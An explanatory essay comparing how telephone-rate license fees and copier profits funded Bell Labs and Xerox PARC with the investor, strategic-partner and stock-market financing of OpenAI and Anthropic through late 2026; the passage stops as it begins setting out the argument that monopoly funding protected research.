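# How investor financing sets OpenAI and Anthropic apart from Bell Labs and Xerox PARC

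## How telephone and copier revenue paid for Bell Labs and PARC

Bell Labs and Xerox PARC were American corporate laboratories of the twentieth century, and revenue from a parent company that dominated its market funded each of them. Bell Labs belonged to the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), whose Bell System ran most of the country's telephones. PARC, the Palo Alto Research Center, belonged to Xerox, which made its money from office copiers. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence, had no such parent and grew with money from outside investors. Whether it matters who pays for a research laboratory depends largely on which account the money comes from and who has the power to refuse it.

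Research and development is the work of gaining new knowledge and turning it into something a company can make or use. A monopoly is a market with a single seller. Regulated rates are prices that a public commission must approve. An equity investor gives a company money in exchange for part ownership, and gains only if that stake pays dividends or rises in value. A stock-market listing puts a company's shares on a public exchange, where early investors can sell them. Bell Labs and PARC were monopoly research labs in the sense that a dominant parent company paid for them. OpenAI and Anthropic are investor-financed labs because each is its own company and spends outside investors' money on research until its revenue covers the cost.

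*Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, a letter to Physics Today, gives the usual account of how Bell Labs was funded. A few pennies of every dollar Americans spent on toll calls supported research and development at Bell Labs and at Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm. This assured income let managers back risky projects that might take decades to pay off, or never do so. MIT Technology Review's *Bell Labs Is Dead, Long Live Bell Labs* calls the levy a "research tax". The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) also describes a tax, approved by state regulators, on the service revenues of most of the Bell telephone companies. The council credits it with almost six decades of research that produced the transistor, the laser and information theory.

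The word "tax" doesn't specify how large the charge was or what it paid for. State utility commissions had to ask about both, because they decided how much of the charge could go on their residents' telephone bills.

### The license contract

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979) resulted from what the commission believed was the first complete investigation of the arrangement. AT&T then headed a group of 23 local telephone companies. It also owned Western Electric, and the two together owned Bell Labs, which they had set up as a nonprofit corporation. AT&T held about 90 percent of the common stock of Pacific Telephone and Telegraph, California's main telephone company.

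Each local company paid AT&T a fee under a license contract. In return, AT&T gave advice and assistance on the telephone business, provided legal, financial, accounting and engineering services, and did continuous fundamental research whose results the local companies could use. No local company could buy the research separately, or decline it and keep the other services.

*Toward an Analysis of Telephone License Contracts and Measured Rates*, a study by Buckalew, Czamanski and McDermott for Maryland's utility commission, traced the fee back to 1902. For more than two decades each company paid 4.5 percent of its gross revenue, and this fee also covered the rent of its telephones. In 1925 the companies paid $30.2 million for services that had cost AT&T $26.5 million. Regulators and the public criticized the difference, and AT&T lowered the fee to 4 percent the next year. It cut the fee to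 2 percent in 1927, when it began selling telephones to the companies instead of renting them, then to 1.5 percent in 1928 and 1 percent in 1948.

*Decision No. 42529* of the California Public Utilities Commission describes the dispute that led to the 1948 cut. The commission objected that a percentage fee rises with revenue even when AT&T does no more work for it. Three interim rate increases had just added about $330,000 a year to Pacific's fee, with no appreciable extra service in return. The commission told Pacific to seek a new arrangement based on cost, but AT&T refused, saying its costs already exceeded what Pacific paid. After the commission ordered Pacific to show cause why it should keep paying the fee at all, AT&T lowered the percentage but continued to base the fee on revenue.

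Until October 1, 1974, the companies paid 1 percent of their adjusted revenues. From then on, AT&T added up each year the cost of the license services, a return on the capital it used to provide them, and the income tax on that return. It then subtracted its patent royalties and divided the result among the companies. Buckalew and colleagues report that each company's payment was capped at 2.5 percent of its revenue.

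When the Bell System adopted cost as the basis for the payments, a quarter of a century after California asked for it, Pacific's payment jumped from $29.6 million in 1974 to $46.7 million in 1975, a rise of 57 percent. In Maryland the local company's payment more than doubled between 1974 and 1977, and Buckalew and colleagues asked whether the benefits had doubled as well. Regulators in Kentucky and Massachusetts decided to keep allowing only 1 percent. Most of Pacific's increase came from services other than research under the contract. The research cost allocated to Pacific rose by about 14 percent in 1975, roughly in line with the years before.

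### Research money and product money

This fee funded only part of Bell Labs. Western Electric paid for "specific development and design", which meant turning a known technology into a product that a factory could make. It recovered the cost in the price of the equipment. The license contract fee paid for "research and fundamental development", which ranged from solid-state physics to the layout of the telephone network.

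Kenneth McKay, a Bell Labs executive vice president, told the California Public Utilities Commission that about 25 percent of the license money went to basic research, which he defined as a search for fundamental scientific understanding. Another 40 percent went to applied research, which ranged from experiments much like basic research to tests of whether a new technology was feasible and how long it would last in service. Most of the rest paid for systems engineering, which meant planning the network and how new equipment would fit into it. The remainder paid for checking the quality of Western Electric's products and handling patents. McKay's percentages were estimates. Bell Labs did not keep its accounts under these headings, except for quality and patents, and the commission complained that it often could not tell which heading a project belonged under.

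Bell Labs received more money for product design than from license fees. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, reported in *Information Technology R&D* (1985) that Bell Labs had a budget of $2 billion and 25,000 employees in 1982. Western Electric paid 54 percent of the budget to have its products designed and another 3 percent for government contracts. The telephone companies paid 11 percent for computer information systems. AT&T paid the remaining 32 percent for research and systems engineering, mostly out of license fees.

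Western Electric's No. 4 ESS, an electronic switch for the top level of the telephone network, cost more than $400 million, including $150 million for development, according to a February 1976 article in Physics Today. In the year to April 1976, the license contract supported $218 million of work at Bell Labs. About $55 million of that was basic research, based on McKay's percentages. Developing the one switch, over however many years it took, cost nearly three times as much as a year of basic research in all the laboratory's fields.

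The share of Bell Labs' work that counts as research depends on the definition. The Office of Technology Assessment put it at about 10 percent of the budget, counting only projects with no specific short-term benefit. MIT Technology Review gives about 1,300 people out of a workforce of roughly 24,000, or about 5 percent. Including McKay's "applied research" would make the share much larger. The definition matters when comparing Bell Labs with a present-day AI company, because Bell Labs spent most of its money on engineering for its own factory and network.

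### What a subscriber paid

A regulated telephone company could not simply raise its prices to pay for a laboratory. As Buckalew and colleagues describe the procedure, a commission put a value on the company's property (the "rate base"), chose a rate of return that would attract enough capital, and from these worked out how much revenue the company might collect in a year. That revenue also had to cover operating expenses. In symbols:

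R = E + rB

Here R is the yearly revenue the company may collect, E is the expenses the commission accepts, B is the rate base and r is the rate of return. The license fee was part of E, so each dollar of research added a dollar to R, which subscribers paid. The owners' return, rB, did not change. The company's right to recover an approved expense from its customers' bills is called cost pass-through.

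According to California's figures, Pacific paid AT&T $69.4 million under the license contract in 1977, or 2.08 percent of its operating expenses including taxes. In the period the commission examined, about 40 percent of license-contract expense arose at Bell Labs. If that proportion still held in 1977, Bell Labs accounted for about 0.8 percent of Pacific's operating expenses. That share includes systems engineering, quality work and patents as well as research. Applying McKay's percentages isolates the research portion.

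| Out of every $100 of Pacific's operating expenses in 1977 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All services under the license contract | $2.08 |
| Work at Bell Labs | $0.83 |
| Basic and applied research | $0.54 |
| Basic research alone | $0.21 |

National figures are consistent with this. Research in the Office of Technology Assessment's narrow sense took a tenth of Bell Labs' $2 billion budget in 1982, or $200 million, which was around 0.3 percent of the Bell System's annual revenue of about $69 billion. That is well under one cent of each dollar subscribers paid, so the "few pennies" in the Physics Today letter make sense only if they include Western Electric's product development.

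Because the levy was so small and spread over so many bills, it could grow for a long time without much notice. Pacific's yearly share of Bell Labs' research and fundamental development rose from $6.5 million in 1965 to $19.2 million in 1975, increasing by at least about 6 percent every year. Inflation and the growth of the network explain some of this, but such steady increases gave a laboratory director little reason to worry about the next year's funding.

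Bell Labs' research was therefore mostly a running expense, which the local companies charged to subscribers along with wages and repairs, rather than something AT&T funded from surplus profits. As long as the commissions accepted the charge, AT&T's shareholders did not have to give up a dividend for it. Buckalew and colleagues noted that it was odd to finance research from customers' payments, since an ordinary company would treat it as an investment and raise capital. They also pointed out that present subscribers paid the fee, while most research helps future ones. Subscribers had never agreed to pay in advance for later improvements to their service, such as those from the transistor. The local companies had little say either. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that they had little control over how AT&T spent their contributions and no way to withdraw.

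Subscribers also paid for product design, but indirectly. Western Electric included its design costs in the price of switches and cable. The telephone companies bought this equipment and added it to their rate base, so subscribers paid for it over the years, plus a return on the investment. For equipment used inside the network, the choice between the two accounts mainly affected when subscribers paid. The choice mattered far more where Western Electric had competitors.

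### California's attempt to move the bill

By the 1970s Western Electric had competitors. In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission had begun to let customers attach their own equipment to the Bell network, and other makers of telephones and office switchboards entered the market. These makers had to recover their research costs through their prices. The staff of the California commission argued that Western Electric could leave part of its research costs on household telephone bills and undercut them. Compath and the California Interconnect Association, both from the competing equipment trade, sided with the staff.

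Lloyd Humphrey, an accountant on the commission's staff, studied the 85 projects that Bell Labs charged to the license contract. He concluded that $153.9 million of the $218.0 million they cost in a year, or 71 percent, was for product development and that Western Electric should pay it. This share included almost all of the basic and applied research. Humphrey reasoned that the work, however theoretical, had led to products such as the laser, the transistor and the silicon solar cell. Many of the research projects also closely resembled projects that Western Electric was already paying for. For example, the license contract paid for "Fundamental Development of Magnetic Devices" while Western Electric paid for "Development and Design of Magnetic Devices", and people in the same departments worked on both. In the proceedings of the 1940s, a witness for a group of cities around Los Angeles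 had already proposed charging Bell Labs' costs to Western Electric, as the California Public Utilities Commission noted at the time.

Pacific's witnesses replied that Humphrey had mistaken science for product design. McKay said the first transistor was laboratory apparatus that showed a solid could amplify a signal, and that it had no commercial use at that stage. His better example was the tiny lasers that send light down an optical fiber. Two years earlier, these had run for an average of 10,000 hours before failing, which was long enough for a trial in Chicago but far too short for regular service. Basic researchers at Bell Labs developed a way to follow the laser's aging. They saw that a pinpoint defect grew into a line and destroyed the device, and traced the fracture to elements migrating within the crystal. Applied researchers then devised a structure immune to this process, which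 raised the average life to a million hours, though the Bell System wanted ten million. A telephone company that planned to lay fiber needed this knowledge, even though none of the work was product design.

Morris Tanenbaum, an AT&T vice president, warned in 1978 that much of the research at Bell Labs would probably end if the operating companies stopped paying for it, because it went far beyond what manufacturers normally support and no single telephone company could afford it. Tanenbaum spoke for the company that collected the fee, and nobody could check his prediction at the time, but it shows what AT&T thought the fee was for.

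The project that did AT&T the most damage was Case 38896, "Engineering Studies of Business Communications Systems", which Humphrey had let through. Bell Labs had authorized about $3.5 million a year for it in 1975 and 1976, all chargeable to the license contract. The commission read the file and found that the work mainly concerned standards, features and pricing models for Western Electric's office switchboards, especially the Dimension. Household subscribers were helping to pay for developing a product that Western Electric built for the business market, against competitors who had no such help. Pacific made matters worse by refusing to produce the files on six other projects.

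The California Public Utilities Commission rejected both sides' tests and asked whether spending was of direct and primary benefit to the people who paid telephone rates. By that standard, Humphrey's argument went too far, because it implied that no one could improve a method without creating a product. But the commission also rejected a clean break between research and design. It thought it unrealistic to picture product designers waiting at the door "for Prometheus to spring forth with a torch of fire". It concluded that basic and applied research were equally useful to the network and to the makers of competitive products, and allowed Pacific to charge subscribers for 50 percent of the cost.

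The commission did not derive the figure of one half from any measurement. It applied the same fraction to systems engineering, partly because of the missing files. Pacific had to show that its expenses were reasonable, and refusing to produce evidence counted as failing to do so. Subscribers still paid the full cost of quality checks and patent work.

The commission had no power to cancel the license contract or to tell AT&T how to finance a laboratory, so Pacific kept paying AT&T the same amount as before, and Bell Labs lost nothing directly. But the commission had taken the other half of the payment out of E in the formula, so Pacific's owners had to cover that half from their return. Of the 54 cents of research in the table, California's subscribers would now pay about 27. AT&T's shareholders would pay most of the rest, because AT&T owned nine-tenths of Pacific.

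The ruling lowered the revenue Pacific could collect within California by a modest $5.8 million a year across all license-contract services, including Bell Labs, and the commission ordered a plan for refunds. The reduction would have been larger if the new deductions had not replaced some rough percentage cuts from an earlier decision. But the ruling established that the pass-through had limits, and that a commission could tighten them once the Bell System began to sell in competitive markets. Bell Labs' protection depended on regulators in each state agreeing that science was part of the telephone service. The arrangement lasted until the breakup of the Bell System, which, as the National Research Council notes, ended the license fee.

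### Xerox and the copier

Copier revenue paid for PARC, which had no license contract and no commission. Xerox introduced its first successful office copier, the 914, in 1959 and rented out most of the machines. Customers paid $95 a month, which covered 2,000 copies, and about four cents for each additional copy. Offices wanted many more copies than anyone had expected. Patents kept rivals out of plain-paper copying until the 1970s, when the Federal Trade Commission brought an antitrust case and Xerox agreed in 1975 to license its patents. For more than a decade, the company collected a small charge on a very large number of copies, much as AT&T did on telephone calls.

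But Xerox, unlike the Bell System, set its own prices. No regulator set them to cover approved research plus a fair return for shareholders. Each dollar Xerox spent on a laboratory therefore reduced its pretax profit by a dollar. If customers would have accepted a higher price, Xerox could have charged it without the laboratory. Copier customers supplied the cash, but the spending came out of the shareholders' profit. The idea of research as a gift from surplus earnings therefore describes PARC rather well, though it fits Bell Labs badly.

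Xerox opened PARC in 1970, a year after buying a computer manufacturer, Scientific Data Systems, for stock worth more than $900 million. Jacob Goldman, the company's chief scientist, argued that a company in the computer business needed a research laboratory for it. Peter McColough, the chief executive, had told Wall Street analysts that Xerox meant to take the lead in what he called "the architecture of information". The phrase was vague, and he had no particular machine in mind. Executives at headquarters worried about what would happen to a copier company if offices moved from paper to screens, and they expected the new laboratory to find out and to give Xerox a place in that market. PARC's first director, the physicist George Pake, had wide freedom to choose whom to hire and what they should work on.

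This gave PARC's researchers some advantages over those at Bell Labs. They did not have to show regulators that an experiment would help current copier customers, and no state commission accountant reviewed their projects one by one. No government settlement confined Xerox to a single line of business, as one had confined AT&T since 1956. Xerox could fund work on personal computers and office networks and was free to sell the results, though other companies later had more success with several of them.

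The same freedom left PARC's funding less secure. It came from the corporate budget, and Xerox's management could raise, cut or end it in any year without outside approval. Bell Labs' managers could point to the yearly cost study, contracts with all the local companies and a long series of rate decisions, while PARC's director relied on the support of a few executives on the other side of the country. Those executives could support PARC most easily while copier profits were high. When profits came under pressure, PARC competed for money with the next copier, and the people choosing between them had spent their careers in copiers.

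AT&T and Xerox were listed companies throughout this period, so equity investors always had a stake in their laboratories. At AT&T, telephone subscribers paid for research first and shareholders came second. At Xerox, shareholders bore the cost themselves, out of profits the company had already earned. Neither laboratory had to raise money from investors before it could start work.

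## Where OpenAI's and Anthropic's money comes from

OpenAI and Anthropic had to raise money before they had anything to sell. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with pledges of $1 billion from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other technology backers. Donations could not keep up with the cost of training large models, so in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm that could accept investment, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. A group of former OpenAI researchers led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 as a for-profit company. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who also funds AI safety research, led its first funding round. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second.

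The table lists the main funding rounds to December 2026. Figures for the rounds from September 2025 to May 2026 come mostly from the investment firm inter.capital. The valuation is the whole company's worth at the price the new investors paid, including their new money.

| Company | Date | Amount ($bn) | Main investors | Valuation ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dec 2015 | 1 (pledged) | Individual and corporate donors | None |
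| OpenAI | Jul 2019 | 1 | Microsoft | Not announced |
| OpenAI | Jan 2023 | 10 (press reports) | Microsoft | Not announced |
| OpenAI | Oct 2024 | 6.6 | Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia, SoftBank | 157 |
| OpenAI | Mar 2025 | 40 | SoftBank | 300 |
| OpenAI | Mar 2026 | 122 | Amazon (50), Nvidia (30), SoftBank (30) | 852 |
| Anthropic | May 2021 | 0.124 | Jaan Tallinn | Not announced |
| Anthropic | Apr 2022 | 0.58 | Sam Bankman-Fried | Not announced |
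| Anthropic | 2023–2025 | 8 | Amazon (convertible notes) | Varied |
| Anthropic | Mar 2025 | 3.5 | Lightspeed | 61.5 |
| Anthropic | Sep 2025 | 13 | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed | 183 |
| Anthropic | Nov 2025 | Up to 15 | Nvidia (up to 10), Microsoft (up to 5) | Not announced |
| Anthropic | Feb 2026 | 29.2 | GIC, Coatue | 380 |
| Anthropic | Apr 2026 | 15 | Google (10), Amazon (5) | 380 |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | 65 | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | 965 |
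| Anthropic | Nov 2026 | 117.6 | Public shareholders (91.6), seven suppliers (26.0) | About 1,500 |

The rows cannot be added to get a total, because some investors paid in installments that may also be included in a later round's figure. Anthropic took in about 950 times as much in November 2026 as in its first round five and a half years earlier.

### Shares sold to funds

A venture fund collects money from pension plans, endowments and wealthy families and buys shares in young companies, hoping to sell them at a profit years later. Venture funds led most of Anthropic's early funding rounds. As the sums grew, Fidelity, T. Rowe Price, Blackstone, Capital Group and other managers of much larger pools of savings also invested.

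These investors receive no interest and have no date on which they can ask for their money back. What they get for it follows from the valuation:

f = A / V

The fraction of a company that new investors own equals the money they put in divided by the company's valuation after the investment. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so its new investors got 6.7 percent of the company. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March in exchange for 14.3 percent.

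When its share price rises, a lab can raise the same money by selling fewer shares. Inter.capital reports that investors in the largest part of Anthropic's May round paid $589.01 a share, against $259.14 in February. At February's price, Anthropic would have had to sell more than twice as many shares to raise the same money. The research firm New Constructs estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). If investors had shared that view before the May round, $65 billion would have bought them 31 percent of the company. An investor-financed lab therefore depends on investors continuing to believe in its future profits, whereas Bell Labs depended on state commissions to accept its costs.

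### Money from governments

Sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of states, have put money into both labs. MGX, which Abu Dhabi's government backs, invested in OpenAI in October 2024. The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's September 2025 round. Singapore's GIC led Anthropic's February 2026 round with the investment firm Coatue, and MGX was a co-leader. inter.capital lists GIC and Temasek, another large Singaporean fund, among the backers of Anthropic's May 2026 round. The companies named these funds but did not disclose how much each one invested, so an outsider cannot work out how much of either lab's money came from governments.

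The size of one purchase is public. In March 2024 a company owned by Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi state fund, agreed to buy about $500 million of Anthropic shares from the bankruptcy estate of FTX. The proceeds went to FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic. Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for those shares on national security grounds.

Anthropic changed its position on Gulf money in 2025. That July, WIRED published a message in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told employees that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Amodei conceded that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't happy about it, but he thought a business could hardly run on the principle that no bad person should profit from its success. He wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without that money Anthropic would find it much harder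 to stay at the frontier.

Amodei distinguished between taking money and giving up control. He still opposed building large AI data centers in the Gulf, which would put the technology within reach of authoritarian governments, and wanted investments that were narrow and purely financial. He also admitted that an investor who might join the next funding round has some soft power over a company that needs the money. Any influence would have come mainly from that need, since small stakes carry few formal rights.

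### Investors that also sell to the labs

The largest sums have come from strategic investors, meaning companies that sell to, buy from or compete with the lab they fund. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied $110 billion of OpenAI's $122 billion round. Amazon and Nvidia, which sell the computing capacity and chips that OpenAI most needs to buy, supplied about two-thirds of the round.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the three biggest hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centers on the largest scale. All three have invested in Anthropic, rent computing capacity to it, sell its Claude models to their own cloud customers and compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that such suppliers could "prioritize their own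 compute needs" and learn about its business from the capacity it orders. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this one follows directly from Anthropic's contracts with these suppliers.

Strategic investors usually invest in a different form from funds. Amazon invested its first $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares if certain conditions are met. Strategic investors also hold mostly non-voting stock. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these Class N shares have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but generally carry no vote. They become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. A supplier can therefore gain from Anthropic's growth without electing anyone to its board.

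Some of the money is conditional. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. The second sum depends on revenue targets and on conditions in Anthropic's compute contracts with other companies. Anthropic says it has historically beaten the targets, but the public copy of the contract omits the figures. If Anthropic misses them, Google may postpone the part tied to revenue, so a revenue shortfall could delay the money while making Anthropic need it more.

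According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the chip designer Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of the quarterly fees that Anthropic owes for leased equipment. Broadcom provides no cash but lets Anthropic defer the fees, adding interest to the debt each quarter at 9 percent a year. The rate on new notes is 13 percent during what the contract calls a breach period. This is ordinary borrowing, which gives Broadcom a fixed claim on Anthropic that a shareholder would not have.

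### Amazon and Anthropic, April 2026

Amazon's April 2026 agreement with Anthropic combines most of these forms. Amazon bought $5 billion of non-voting preferred shares immediately and promised up to $20 billion more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), citing Amazon's quarterly filing, reports that Amazon paid $5 billion of the promised $20 billion in Anthropic's May round. Including the older notes, Amazon had invested $18 billion by the end of June.

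The last $15 billion becomes available in three steps of $5 billion, each when computing capacity under the two companies' contracts reaches a set milestone. The published contract omits the capacity figures. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors reports from an earlier Amazon filing that the facility expires 30 months after Anthropic goes public, which puts the deadline in May 2029.

In return, Anthropic committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, between May 2026 and April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. It can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. According to Zinner, using less capacity than expected does not release Anthropic from the commitment.

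People often call such deals circular because the investor's money returns as the supplier's revenue, but this one is only partly so. Under the April agreement, Amazon will invest up to $25 billion in new money, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, or at least $4.40 for each dollar Amazon invests. Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum is $11 billion a year. The full $25 billion would cover a little over two years of that if Anthropic spent all of it on Amazon's cloud. The other $85 billion must come from customers or other investors.

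That $4.40 is revenue for Amazon rather than profit, since Amazon has to build the data centers, make or buy the chips and pay for the electricity. Sean (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity. Amazon therefore spends first and is paid later by a company whose ability to pay depends on its sales.

Amazon also sells Claude through its cloud marketplace, collects payment from customers and passes it to Anthropic after taking a fee. Sales through all cloud marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon held $6.2 billion of old Anthropic notes that had not converted into shares because conversion would have taken its ownership above a 12 percent limit.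 When these notes fall due, Amazon may choose to recover the loan by withholding money it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

Amazon can waive the 12 percent limit. Just before the listing, Anthropic projected in its filing that Amazon would own 14.7 percent of the company afterward. At the closing price on the first day of trading, a stake of that size was worth roughly $190 billion, more than the minimum in the cloud contract. The shares have so far been the more valuable part of the deal for Amazon, though the gain is unrealized. Before there was a market price, valuing such a stake was partly a matter of judgment. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Amazon and Anthropic had recorded the same notes at values $15.7 billion apart.

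Amazon and Anthropic face different risks. Amazon could build data centers for Anthropic and not be paid, despite having a contract, if Anthropic runs out of money. Its Anthropic shares would lose value for the same reason. Anthropic could owe $11 billion a year for capacity that its customers no longer want. It would still have to pay Amazon in a bad year, and might have to sell new shares at a low price to do so.

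### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI had not published a prospectus by early December 2026. The technology writer Ed Zitron made its audited 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that the company took in $13 billion in 2025, $3 billion more than it had planned, and spent $34 billion. About $19 billion of that spending went to research and development and close to $6 billion to sales and marketing.

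OpenAI's research spending alone was almost one and a half times its revenue in 2025. In 1982, all of Bell Labs, including product design, cost about 3 percent of the Bell System's revenue. The two figures cover somewhat different work, since much of OpenAI's research budget goes into training the models it sells. Still, OpenAI could not have covered its research costs through a charge on customers' bills like the one that funded Bell Labs. It would have had to more than double its revenue from the same customers to break even.

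Cape Fear Advisors put OpenAI's operating loss at $20.92 billion. OpenAI paid around $17 billion, close to half of its total spending, to Microsoft, which is both its largest supplier of computing and one of its owners. That was more than OpenAI earned from all its customers together. Microsoft and SoftBank in turn accounted for about 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

The net loss was much larger, at $60.4 billion, mostly because of accounting charges rather than the cost of running a laboratory. When a company has promised investors shares through notes or similar contracts, and the shares rise in value, accounting rules treat the promise as a bigger debt. The company records the increase as a charge, although it has paid out no cash. Anthropic's accounts show the same effect on a larger scale.

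### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). In the first half of that year, computing and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue. In the first half of 2026, they cost 55 percent of revenue, because revenue had grown much faster than the computing bill. Revenue for those six months was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier.

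Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar obligations. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) calculated that the company made an operating profit of $1.62 billion, excluding these charges and the cost of paying employees in shares. That figure somewhat overstates the company's profitability, because paying employees in shares is a cost to the other owners. The cash figures are harder to dispute. Operations brought in $3.93 billion, and the company spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment.

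Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.96 billion in the third quarter, but the company went from an operating income of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). Computing costs had risen, and each dollar spent on computing brought in less revenue. Anthropic is close to covering its present costs from sales, so a single quarter's computing costs can determine whether it makes a profit or a loss.

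By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still held $131 billion. Tully gives $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, which may leave out assets that take longer to sell. By either figure, Anthropic had spent little of what investors gave it. But much of the money had only just arrived, and Anthropic had already promised to spend far more than it held.

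### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Press reports in the fall of 2026 put Anthropic's compute commitments at anywhere from $518 billion to nearly $900 billion. A compute commitment is a contract to buy a set amount of computing capacity over several years. Much of the difference between the totals comes from which contracts each writer counts.

Anthropic's firmest commitments are its minimum payments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. These came to $269.4 billion in the October prospectus, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), and to $276.2 billion after an amendment raised Google's share. Leases of Broadcom equipment add $161.2 billion. Up to $120.5 billion is for capacity from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after the first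 months of 2027. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for Google-designed chips to be delivered between 2028 and 2031, but it doesn't include this estimate in its table of contractual obligations.

Tully counts $630 billion and appears to leave out this last item. Adding it gives $755 billion to $780 billion, close to the roughly $800 billion in both Mowshowitz and Parekh (2026), in *AI*. By mid-November, after further amendments, AsiaOne put the total at nearly $900 billion. The part that Anthropic cannot cancel, which Tully puts at $441 billion, is more useful for judging the danger.

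Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that by June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. That is roughly one-fortieth of what it must pay out. The payments stretch over many years, and Anthropic is trying to move large customers to contracts with minimum purchases, so the gap may narrow.

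Under the license contract, telephone rates covered the research costs that state commissions accepted. Anthropic has taken on fixed payments, and no regulator will raise its prices if demand falls. AsiaOne reports that Meta, one of Anthropic's largest customers, already wants to use Claude less as it builds more of its own models.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of its suppliers also rely on borrowed money to buy chips and build data centers, and that capacity could come late, cost more or never arrive if they can no longer get credit. Anthropic's own cash would be of limited help in that case.

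### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The sale as first announced was 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, and the banks running it then used their option to buy another 147 million. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had raised $93.5 billion, the largest stock-market debut on record. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this before fees, and a few existing shareholders received the rest.

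Those shareholders sold only about 2 percent of the shares on offer, so almost all the money went to the company. Many other listings give early investors the chance to turn their shares into cash.

Seven companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All seven make chips or memory, or rent out computing capacity. More than a fifth of the new money therefore came from the industry that Anthropic will pay for computing.

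At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and other promised shares. The shares opened at $111.50 and ended the first day at $97. That closing price valued the company at $1.3 trillion, according to Bhuiyan (2026) in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*. Anthropic had set aside up to a fifth of the shares for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), so its owners now include ordinary savers.

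OpenAI was still private in early December. Its annualized revenue had passed $40 billion in July, and reporters expected it to list its shares in 2027 at the earliest. It was seeking more private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

Anthropic now gets money from its stock market listing as well as from customers and private backers. By the end of October, customers were paying at a rate of $81 billion a year, enough to cover nearly all of its running costs. Investors still supply most of the reserve that backs its spending commitments. They put in about $109 billion between February and May 2026, according to inter.capital, while operations brought in less than $4 billion in the first half of the year. The listing then roughly doubled the reserve to about $240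 billion, a little over half of the payments Anthropic cannot cancel.

Public shareholders cannot ask Anthropic to return that money. If they want out, they can only sell their shares to someone else, and Anthropic keeps the cash. But the price at which Anthropic can sell new shares, or use them to pay its researchers, now changes every trading day.

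## The case that monopoly funding protected research and investors do not

Critics of investor financing object to this dependence on a share price. In their view, a laboratory does its most valuable work when no outsider can withdraw the money for lack of quick results, and AT&T's monopoly gave Bell Labs that security. No single writer makes the whole case, but economists, a historian of Bell Labs and recent critics of OpenAI and Anthropic each supply part of it. In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

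1. Basic research pays off late and unpredictably, and much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it.
2. A company will therefore do much of it only if it can survive the wait and keep enough of the benefit.
3. A secure monopoly can do both.
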